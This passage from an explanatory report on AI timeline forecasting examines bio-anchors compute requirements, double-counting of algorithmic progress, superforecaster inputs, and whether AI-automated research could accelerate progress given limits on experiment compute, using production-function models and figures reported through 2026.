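A changing share does affect the trend in final-run compute. Suppose total research compute grows fivefold a year while the final-run share falls from 10 to 5 percent over two years. Final-run compute then grows only about 3.5-fold a year. Something like this happened with GPT-5, whose final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's even though OpenAI's research compute had grown.

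### Paying for search and getting it free

The other double-counting error concerns algorithms. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, published by Open Philanthropy, counts all algorithmic progress as growth in effective compute. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use compute. If the forecaster also adds the compute used for search to the requirement, they count the same work twice, once as required compute and once as an improvement that needs no compute.

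There are two consistent ways to calculate the date. One is to set the requirement at the compute for a single training run, project algorithmic progress, and add nothing for search, because the experiments behind that progress already come out of the budget in step 3. The other is to hold algorithms fixed as of a stated date, add the compute for all the search still to be done, and project growth only in physical compute.

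Mixing them can push the date in either direction. Suppose that the largest run today is four orders of magnitude short of the requirement, that training compute grows fivefold a year, and that algorithms improve threefold a year. Together these give 15-fold growth a year, so the wait is 3.4 years. Multiplying the requirement by ten for search raises the wait to 4.3 years, but most or all of the added time covers experiments that the trend already includes. With an evolutionary anchor, the date comes out too early instead. The anchor assumes that developers have to find the design by brute force, and the projected algorithmic progress then sharply cuts the compute required for that search every year.

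Cotra let her evolution anchor fall over time, reasoning that a harder problem leaves more room for better algorithms. That is defensible, but a forecaster who does this drops the assumption that developers can do no better than natural selection.

The overlap is partial. Some progress comes from rivals, academics, or ideas that take almost no compute to test. And if advanced AI needs a kind of learning system that today's research isn't producing, the historical trend doesn't include the search for that system, so the forecaster should count that search separately.

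A forecast is also inconsistent if it puts the whole budget into the final run but keeps the usual rate of algorithmic progress. A developer that uses 10 percent of its compute for the final run would get a one-time gain of one order of magnitude in training compute by stopping all its experiments. If its algorithms then stopped improving, it would lose 0.48 orders of magnitude a year relative to a rival whose algorithms kept improving threefold a year, and it would be behind after about two years.

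### From project budgets to final runs

Cotra's own spending projection started from the budget for a whole project to train a transformative model. By the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, and she thought one might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for a project this promising, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She concluded that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a project by about 2040.

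She estimated the cost of the final run by dividing the project's cost by the ratio of all-in costs to the final run's compute cost. All-in costs include salaries, data, training environments and smaller experiments. She put the ratio at 10 to 100 when she wrote, but expected it to fall to between 2 and 10 as projects grew and waste became more expensive. That gave about $100 billion for the final run in 2040. Since she also expected a $1 billion run in 2025, spending had to double about every 2.3 years in between. She capped long-term spending on the final run at 1 percent of the largest economy's output. For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 percent of a year's US output, spread over five years.

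If a project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, the final run's share is 10 to 50 percent. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost 10.4 times as much as its final runs, even before salaries, so by that measure the ratio had not yet fallen into her range. For a $500 billion project, a ratio of 10 leaves $50 billion for the final run and a ratio of 5 leaves $100 billion. Halving the final run delays the estimated date by about five months if training compute grows fivefold a year.

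Her method contains the split exactly once. A critic who moves her date later because she "forgot the experiments" repeats the first double-counting error.

### The same model with other people's numbers

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and 89 experts made predictions about catastrophic risks. Three of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts their median answers into the model and leaves Cotra's requirements unchanged.

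| Input or result | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Spending on that run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (revised in 2022) | 7 × 10^17 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Better algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that enough compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
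| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | about 2090 |

The disagreement about spending and prices moves the median by about 40 years. Together, those two inputs make physical compute grow 1.7-fold a year in Cotra's version and 1.3-fold in the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' faster algorithmic progress makes up for most of the difference at first, but Cotra's model limits the total gain from algorithms, so that progress eventually stops. After that, a final-run share of 10 percent would delay the date by about four years with Cotra's inputs and nine with the superforecasters'.

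The comparison has weaknesses. The question about algorithms covered only image classification up to 2030, and the one about prices covered retail prices, which are two or three times what big companies pay. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 35 percent chance of enough compute by 2070, but their own median probability of transformative AI by then was 3.75 percent in a survey at the end of the tournament. They presumably doubted the model's compute requirements or that compute is what matters.

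The superforecasters badly underestimated spending. By 2023, estimates of the cost of the most expensive training run exceeded their forecast for the end of 2024. Epoch AI's inputs for GPT-4.5 imply a cost of about $390 million, which is eleven times the superforecasters' figure and two fifths of Cotra's. Hadshar reports that many of the superforecasters applied a modest multiplier to current costs, while Cotra worked backwards from what companies could afford.

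One team in the tournament suggested that future AI might consist of separate modules, so that single experiments stay small even while total spending rises drastically. In the notation above, P would grow while f fell, and a forecaster who tracked only the largest runs would miss most of the growth.

### Where the growth estimates went wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* breaks down the error in Cotra's and Davidson's growth rates, using John Crox's comparison of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data. Both forecasters came close on willingness to spend and on the price of compute. They left out the growing length of training runs, and they expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, but the measured rate was about 200 percent.

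Their total of 3.6-fold growth therefore implies that physical compute grew about 2.8-fold, when it actually grew 3.6-fold. On a log scale, algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the shortfall and physical compute for the rest. The missing growth in physical compute, about 1.3-fold a year, is close to the growth in training time.

Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had researched least. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's result for image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test and nobody could do that for transformative AI. The retrospective instead attributes the miss to the fact that matching an old image classifier was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while harder tasks had much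 more room.

With newer numbers, Crox's version of Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030, compared with Davidson's 2043. About half of the change comes from a lower compute requirement rather than faster growth. Crox inferred the lower requirement from the small part of AI research that systems could already automate.

The retrospective also reports that the choice of anchors mattered surprisingly little. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, so keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The growth rate matters more because it determines how long the whole gap takes to close. Crossing ten orders of magnitude takes 18 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and ten at 10.7-fold, while doubling the final-run share brings the date forward by six months at the first rate and less than four at the second. Marius Hobbhahn pointed out in 2022 that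 Cotra's model treated the rates for prices and algorithms as single numbers instead of ranges, which made its results look more certain than they were.

### One forecast, three assumptions about search

This example uses the short-horizon requirement of 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and starts at the end of 2026 with a largest run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The 5 × 10^26 figure is already for a final run, so the forecast doesn't require a final-run share.

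If the design is known, the forecaster adds no compute for search. Efficiency has tripled each year since 2020, so one FLOP now does the work of about 700 in 2020. The largest run is therefore equivalent to 3.6 × 10^29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, and the gap is only 1.4 orders of magnitude.

If search takes as much compute as the final run, the requirement doubles to 2 × 10^31. This assumes the search is added to the experiments developers already run and takes chips away from training. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, developers use about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs, so a search of this size could well fit inside the existing budget and cause no delay.

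If the search takes about as much compute as evolution did, the requirement is 10^41 FLOP. That figure already includes the compute for finding the design, so the forecaster leaves out algorithmic progress and compares the requirement with physical compute. The gap between them is 14.3 orders of magnitude.

| Assumption | Training compute grows 5-fold | Training compute grows 2.5-fold | 5-fold until a run costs 1% of US output, then 1.5-fold |
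|---|---|---|---|
| Design known | early 2028 | mid-2028 | early 2028 |
| Search equal to the final run | mid-2028 | end of 2028 | mid-2028 |
| Search of evolutionary size | 2047 | 2062 | early 2090s |

Doubling the requirement moves the date by three or four months. If we assume an evolutionary search, the date moves by at least two decades, and by more than six decades if spending hits the limit. The 2047 date is hardly a real possibility, since it depends on the impossible budgets described above.

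These are the dates by which somebody could carry out the run, and the early ones depend heavily on the anchor. Cotra gave the short-horizon anchor a weight of 20 percent. With her medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP and a known design, the date under fivefold growth is early 2031. Data, training environments or regulation could delay a project even after it can afford the compute.

The rate of algorithmic progress affects the date far more than a search of ordinary size does. If algorithms had improved by 30 percent a year since 2020, as Cotra and Davidson expected, and kept improving at that rate, the date with a known design would move from early 2028 to mid-2031.

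The starting point is uncertain too. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and a year later nobody had published evidence of a larger run. Either growth has paused or companies have stopped revealing the size of their models. If the fivefold trend has continued without being disclosed, the largest run at the end of 2026 will be about 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP, and the dates in the first two rows of the fivefold column will be almost a year earlier.

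For the evolutionary case, counting the 700-fold algorithmic gain since 2020 and threefold progress from now on would move the date from 2047 to 2036. But most of the 700-fold gain came from reducing the compute needed to train language models, and there is no reason to think it reduced the compute needed to rerun natural selection by the same factor.

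## Forecasting when AI systems run the experiments

The forecasts described so far assume that algorithms improve along a trend, and that experiments either use no compute or take a fixed amount from the training budget. In newer forecasts, algorithmic progress depends on both experiment compute and research labor, which AI systems can increasingly supply. Cutting experiments slows progress in these forecasts, and adding automated researchers speeds it up by an amount that depends on how well labor can make up for scarce compute.

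### From Davidson's model to the AI Futures Project

Davidson's 2023 model, like Cotra's, starts with a compute requirement. His best guess was that training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He assumed that AI able to do a fifth of those tasks would need about four orders of magnitude less. As training runs grow from the lower figure to the higher one, AI does more of the work of designing chips and algorithms, so both improve faster. At the 3.6-fold annual growth that he and Cotra expected, four orders of magnitude would take about seven years. His median was about three years, because of this speedup and because spending rises faster in that period.

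Davidson's forecasting model divides chips between training the largest AI system and running AI systems, some of which do research. A larger training share produces a capable system sooner but leaves less compute for running copies of it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows a fictional company that automates its own research. The accompanying compute forecast divides the company's chips among serving customers, training, generating data, running experiments and running AI researchers. In this forecast, about 6 percent of the chips are enough to run a million AI researchers at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027.

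Experiments limit how much this workforce speeds up progress. In March 2027 of the scenario, the company has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as before. By September it has 300,000 copies of a better model working at 50 times human speed, and progress is about 50 times as fast.

The AI Futures Project's model from the end of 2025 separates the number of experiments a company runs from how much it learns from them. Coding labor and experiment compute together determine the number, while research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running, determines how much the company learns. The model put full automation of coding several years later than the group's earlier forecast did, mainly because it allowed for less help from AI before that point.

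### Labor and experiment compute in one formula

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. Let K be experiment compute and L be research labor, whether from people or AI, both measured relative to today. The pace of algorithmic progress, R, is then

R = [aK^p + (1 − a)L^p]^(1/p)

where a is the weight on compute and p measures how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually convert p into the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − p). If the elasticity is above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on progress. At exactly 1, p is zero and the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a).

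Suppose that a, the weight on compute, is 0.5 and automation multiplies labor by 1,000 while experiment compute stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 1, progress speeds up by the square root of 1,000, or about 32-fold. If the elasticity is 0.5, progress speeds up only about twofold, and adding more labor would barely help. When p is negative, the speedup can't exceed a^(1/p), which is 2 in this case.

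| p | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labor | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling if a = 1/2 | Ceiling if a = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none | none |

The fourfold speed-up in *AI 2027* matches the ceiling for an elasticity of 0.67. The later 50-fold speed-up would exceed that ceiling, so it requires better judgment as well as more labor. This is why the AI Futures Project's later model needs a separate term for taste.

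The weight a matters nearly as much as the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If companies spend on each input in proportion to its weight, a is closer to two thirds than to a half. At p = −0.2, raising a from a half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to less than 8. Two thirds is a rough figure, because the other costs include the final training run as well as experiments.

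These differences greatly affect forecast dates. In the previous section's example, closing a gap of four orders of magnitude took 3.4 years. If automation doubles the pace of algorithmic progress from the start, the wait falls to 2.4 years. If it raises the pace 32-fold, the wait falls to three months, although ideas would probably become harder to find long before then.

### A third use for the chips

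Automated researchers also run on chips, so the budget now has to cover the final run, the experiments and the researchers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu include this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In simplified notation, their research labor is

L = H + I/q

where H is human labor, I is the compute used to run AI researchers and q is the compute that one of them needs. Better algorithms reduce q, so the same chips support more researchers.

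Once AI does nearly all the research, a developer can choose I and K freely. If it wants the fastest progress for a given amount of compute, the best ratio of experiment compute to researcher compute is

K/I = (a/(1 − a))^σ × q^(σ − 1)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity below 1, cheaper researchers should get a smaller share of the chips, because experiments are the scarce input. With an elasticity above 1, they should get a larger share, because each chip now does more good running a researcher than running an experiment.

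Suppose a developer gives half of its compute to the final training run and splits the rest equally between experiments and AI researchers. The even split between training and research is best if the return to research is 1. Now suppose the compute needed to run an AI researcher falls by a factor of 100.

| Elasticity | Final run | Experiments | AI researchers | Research output, compared with before |
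|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 50 |

The final run's share of compute doesn't change, because running AI researchers on less compute raises the output of every research budget by the same factor. In the first row, a developer who kept 25 percent of compute for researchers and 25 percent for experiments would get only twice the earlier output instead of 3.3 times. Moving chips from researchers to experiments therefore partly relieves the bottleneck.

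Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, its research organization logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor. In June 2026, agents still did less work than people. If an agent-workday were as useful as a human one, research labor would be about 4.1 times what people alone supply. At fixed experiment compute and with a = 0.5, progress would be 2.0 times as fast with an elasticity of 1 and 1.6 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.5, so the two assumptions lead to similar forecasts at this stage.

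Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers at the 90th percentile spend more than $7,000 a day.

The last two figures imply an average of at least $940 per researcher per day. For 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year, that is about $235 million, or 2.6 percent of the $9 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on research compute in 2025. The $940 is based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, so the chips probably cost OpenAI less. Unless OpenAI has many thousands of researchers, agents still use much less of its research compute than experiments do.

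### The case that software alone could accelerate

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson asked whether AI could improve itself faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They explained the answer with a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double the software's efficiency. Twice as many researchers can then run on the same chips.

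Progress accelerates when each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Taken literally, that sequence reaches infinite efficiency after eight months.

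Eth and Davidson measure this with the returns to software research, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Progress accelerates when the value is above 1. They took the estimates for image recognition, chess and other fields from *Estimating Idea Production* and raised them to account for gains that training efficiency doesn't measure, such as better prompting and new capabilities. The resulting range is about 1 to 4.

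Growing compute, rather than research, may explain some of that past progress. New hardware let researchers try algorithms that work only at larger scale, and they may have made the easiest discoveries at each new scale. Eth and Davidson therefore cut their range to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips.

That range covers very different outcomes. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes a month. With returns of 2, each doubling takes about 30 percent less time than the one before. With returns of 0.7, each takes 35 percent longer, and efficiency improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. With returns of 0.5, each takes twice as long, so efficiency is up eightfold after seven months and the next doubling takes eight more.

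A developer could use more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs as well as to train better models. If better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, for example, the developer could use a factor of 3 to shorten the run and a factor of 10 to train a better model. Each run would then take a smaller part of the year's compute, so the developer could train more often or run more experiments.

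### Whether experiments would stop it

The usual objection is that researchers have to test ideas to find out which ones work, and tests need chips. As the easy ideas run out, each new one takes more tests. Epoch AI quantified this argument with an estimate from US manufacturing, where a 2014 study put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at 0.7. With a = 0.5, that elasticity implies that AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does today, no matter how many researchers the company had or how clever they were.

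In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replied that economists measure the elasticity of substitution where the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two. He thinks it is too bold to extrapolate from those measurements to changes of many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also come out closer to 1, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize around the newly abundant input. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize in days or weeks.

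Factory studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The sample is small and none of them has seen such a change, but their guess suggests why counting workers could underestimate the benefit of better AI.

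Davidson's most important point is that research depends on the number of experiments, which can grow even when the supply of chips is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Skeptics answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that these get bigger as the runs do. Davidson replies that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has therefore fallen over the past ten years, and this hasn't slowed algorithmic progress.

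This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck, but it doesn't show that the bottleneck is weak. Research staff and total experiment compute both grew during those years and could have made up for the loss. The reply also depends on small trials being informative, which is truer of minor refinements than of new kinds of architecture.

Davidson then estimates p from the ceilings he finds plausible. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up software less than tenfold, since they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimize every part of the system. He also doubts any ceiling below 30, so he puts p between −0.2 and 0. This range assumes that a is 0.5. If a is two thirds, a ceiling of 30 implies a p of about −0.12 and an elasticity closer to 1.

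Overall, he estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI increases effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year with no new hardware. In his preferred range for p, the bottleneck makes little difference until research labor has grown by several orders of magnitude. A forecaster who accepts his argument would therefore expect fast progress at first but be much less sure how far it will go.

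### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity inside AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants the most research for its money uses more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and the size of the response reveals the elasticity:

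ln(K/H) = σ × ln(wage/price of compute) + constant

When wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee if σ is 2.58, and the same amount if σ is zero.

They fitted one version of this equation with research compute measured in FLOP and another with it measured in near-frontier experiments. The number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so each experiment takes more FLOP as the largest models grow.

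| Test | Elasticity, compute in FLOP | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method of pricing compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the main result in the second column is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two columns differ because the prices of compute and experiments moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and companies shifted their spending toward it, as they would if compute could replace labor. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive, and companies still shifted their spending toward them, as they would if labor were of little use without experiments.

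The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. They based this ratio on press reports about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that everything outside the final runs cost about nine times as much as the runs themselves that year. If the assumed ratio is wrong by a constant factor, the elasticity estimate is not biased, but it could be if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption affects the second version most, because a constant ratio fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so only headcount can vary.

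The first version has problems too. If it were right, adding training run size to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. Pricing compute differently also lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call their robustness results qualitatively similar, but a drop below 1 changes the conclusion from no ceiling to a ceiling. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and they estimated many of the wages from job postings and similar sources.

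With an elasticity of 2.58, nearly all research compute would go to AI researchers once they take little compute to run, while with an elasticity near zero, nearly all of it would go to experiments. If only near-frontier experiments count, a larger final run also increases the compute that every experiment needs. In the simple fixed-budget model with search exponent b, the compute multiplier then depends on K divided by the size of the final run, and the best share for experiments rises from b/(1 + b) to b. That is an increase from 17 to 20 percent for b = 0.2, and from 33 to 50 percent for b = 0.5.

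### Measuring the feedback in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing an elasticity. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if people, chips and data stopped growing, and reduce the question to three numbers that have to multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research effort, which they put at 1
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for many AI tests
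- the number of index points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, which they put at 6.5

The condition holds if each additional index point raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the gain from AI was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9 percent per point.

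They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. It also comes from users of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would correspond to only about 4 percent per point. Research output also doesn't rise by the same percentage as engineers' speed, because labor is only one input.

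The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on the return to research. It is about 40 percent if the return is 0.4, the low end of the range given earlier, and about 7 percent if the return is 2.1, the high end. A 9 percent gain would exceed the lower threshold. Their finding that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining is therefore reasonable but far from certain, and they expect the gain per point to keep rising.

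Their formulas also connect the threshold to the compute budget. If companies spend efficiently, the gain per index point equals the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how much a more capable model is worth compared with running more copies of the current one. They put this factor at 0.15 to 0.3. A gain of 15 percent per point would therefore require at least half of all research spending, including salaries, to go to running AI researchers. Even a gain of 9 percent per point would require roughly 30 to 60 percent.

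Nothing published suggests that the share is that high. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100 percent, it started at 1 percent or less, possibly far less. Either the reported productivity gains are too high or the 0.15 to 0.3 range is out of date. The latter is quite possible because the range combines two studies of different tasks and models.

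AI will probably help with some research tasks sooner than with architecture search. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where checking results takes little compute, for example in making a finished model run faster, and less with architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. They show how this could lead to a burst of growth that fades. If a system's compute use is the sum of two equal parts and AI can reduce only one of them, the total can fall by at most half. Similarly, code that already uses chips at 50 percent of their capacity can become at most twice as fast.

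Some evidence suggests that AI is also getting better at choosing experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Better choices would let a developer learn more from the same experiment compute. But Anthropic was testing its own model, and the comparison covers individual decisions, not whole projects.

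Bottlenecks also matter less if AI helps fund more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add a second feedback loop in which AI raises economic output and some of the extra output funds more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result as long as automation spreads fast enough. The total compute budget may therefore speed up along with the algorithms, so forecasts that assume a fixed stock of chips are pessimistic beyond the short term.

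*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes algorithms that let more AI researchers run on the same chips from those that reduce the number of tasks only people can do. It assumes that a developer allocates labor and compute to maximize research output. However, it excludes bottlenecks in training and experiment compute, and it leaves the division of compute among all its uses to later work.

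Better data could come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. As a cheaper alternative, they would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Answers about doubling would probably reveal little about the elasticity. In the formula above with a = 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 33 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, 41 percent if it is 1 and 46 percent if it is 2, and few managers could tell those apart. The differences are easier to see with ten times the researchers, when the speed-ups are 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold and 4.3-fold. OpenAI's agents may soon add that much labor. Its rate of progress would then help to estimate the elasticity, if it also reports how much its experiment compute grew.
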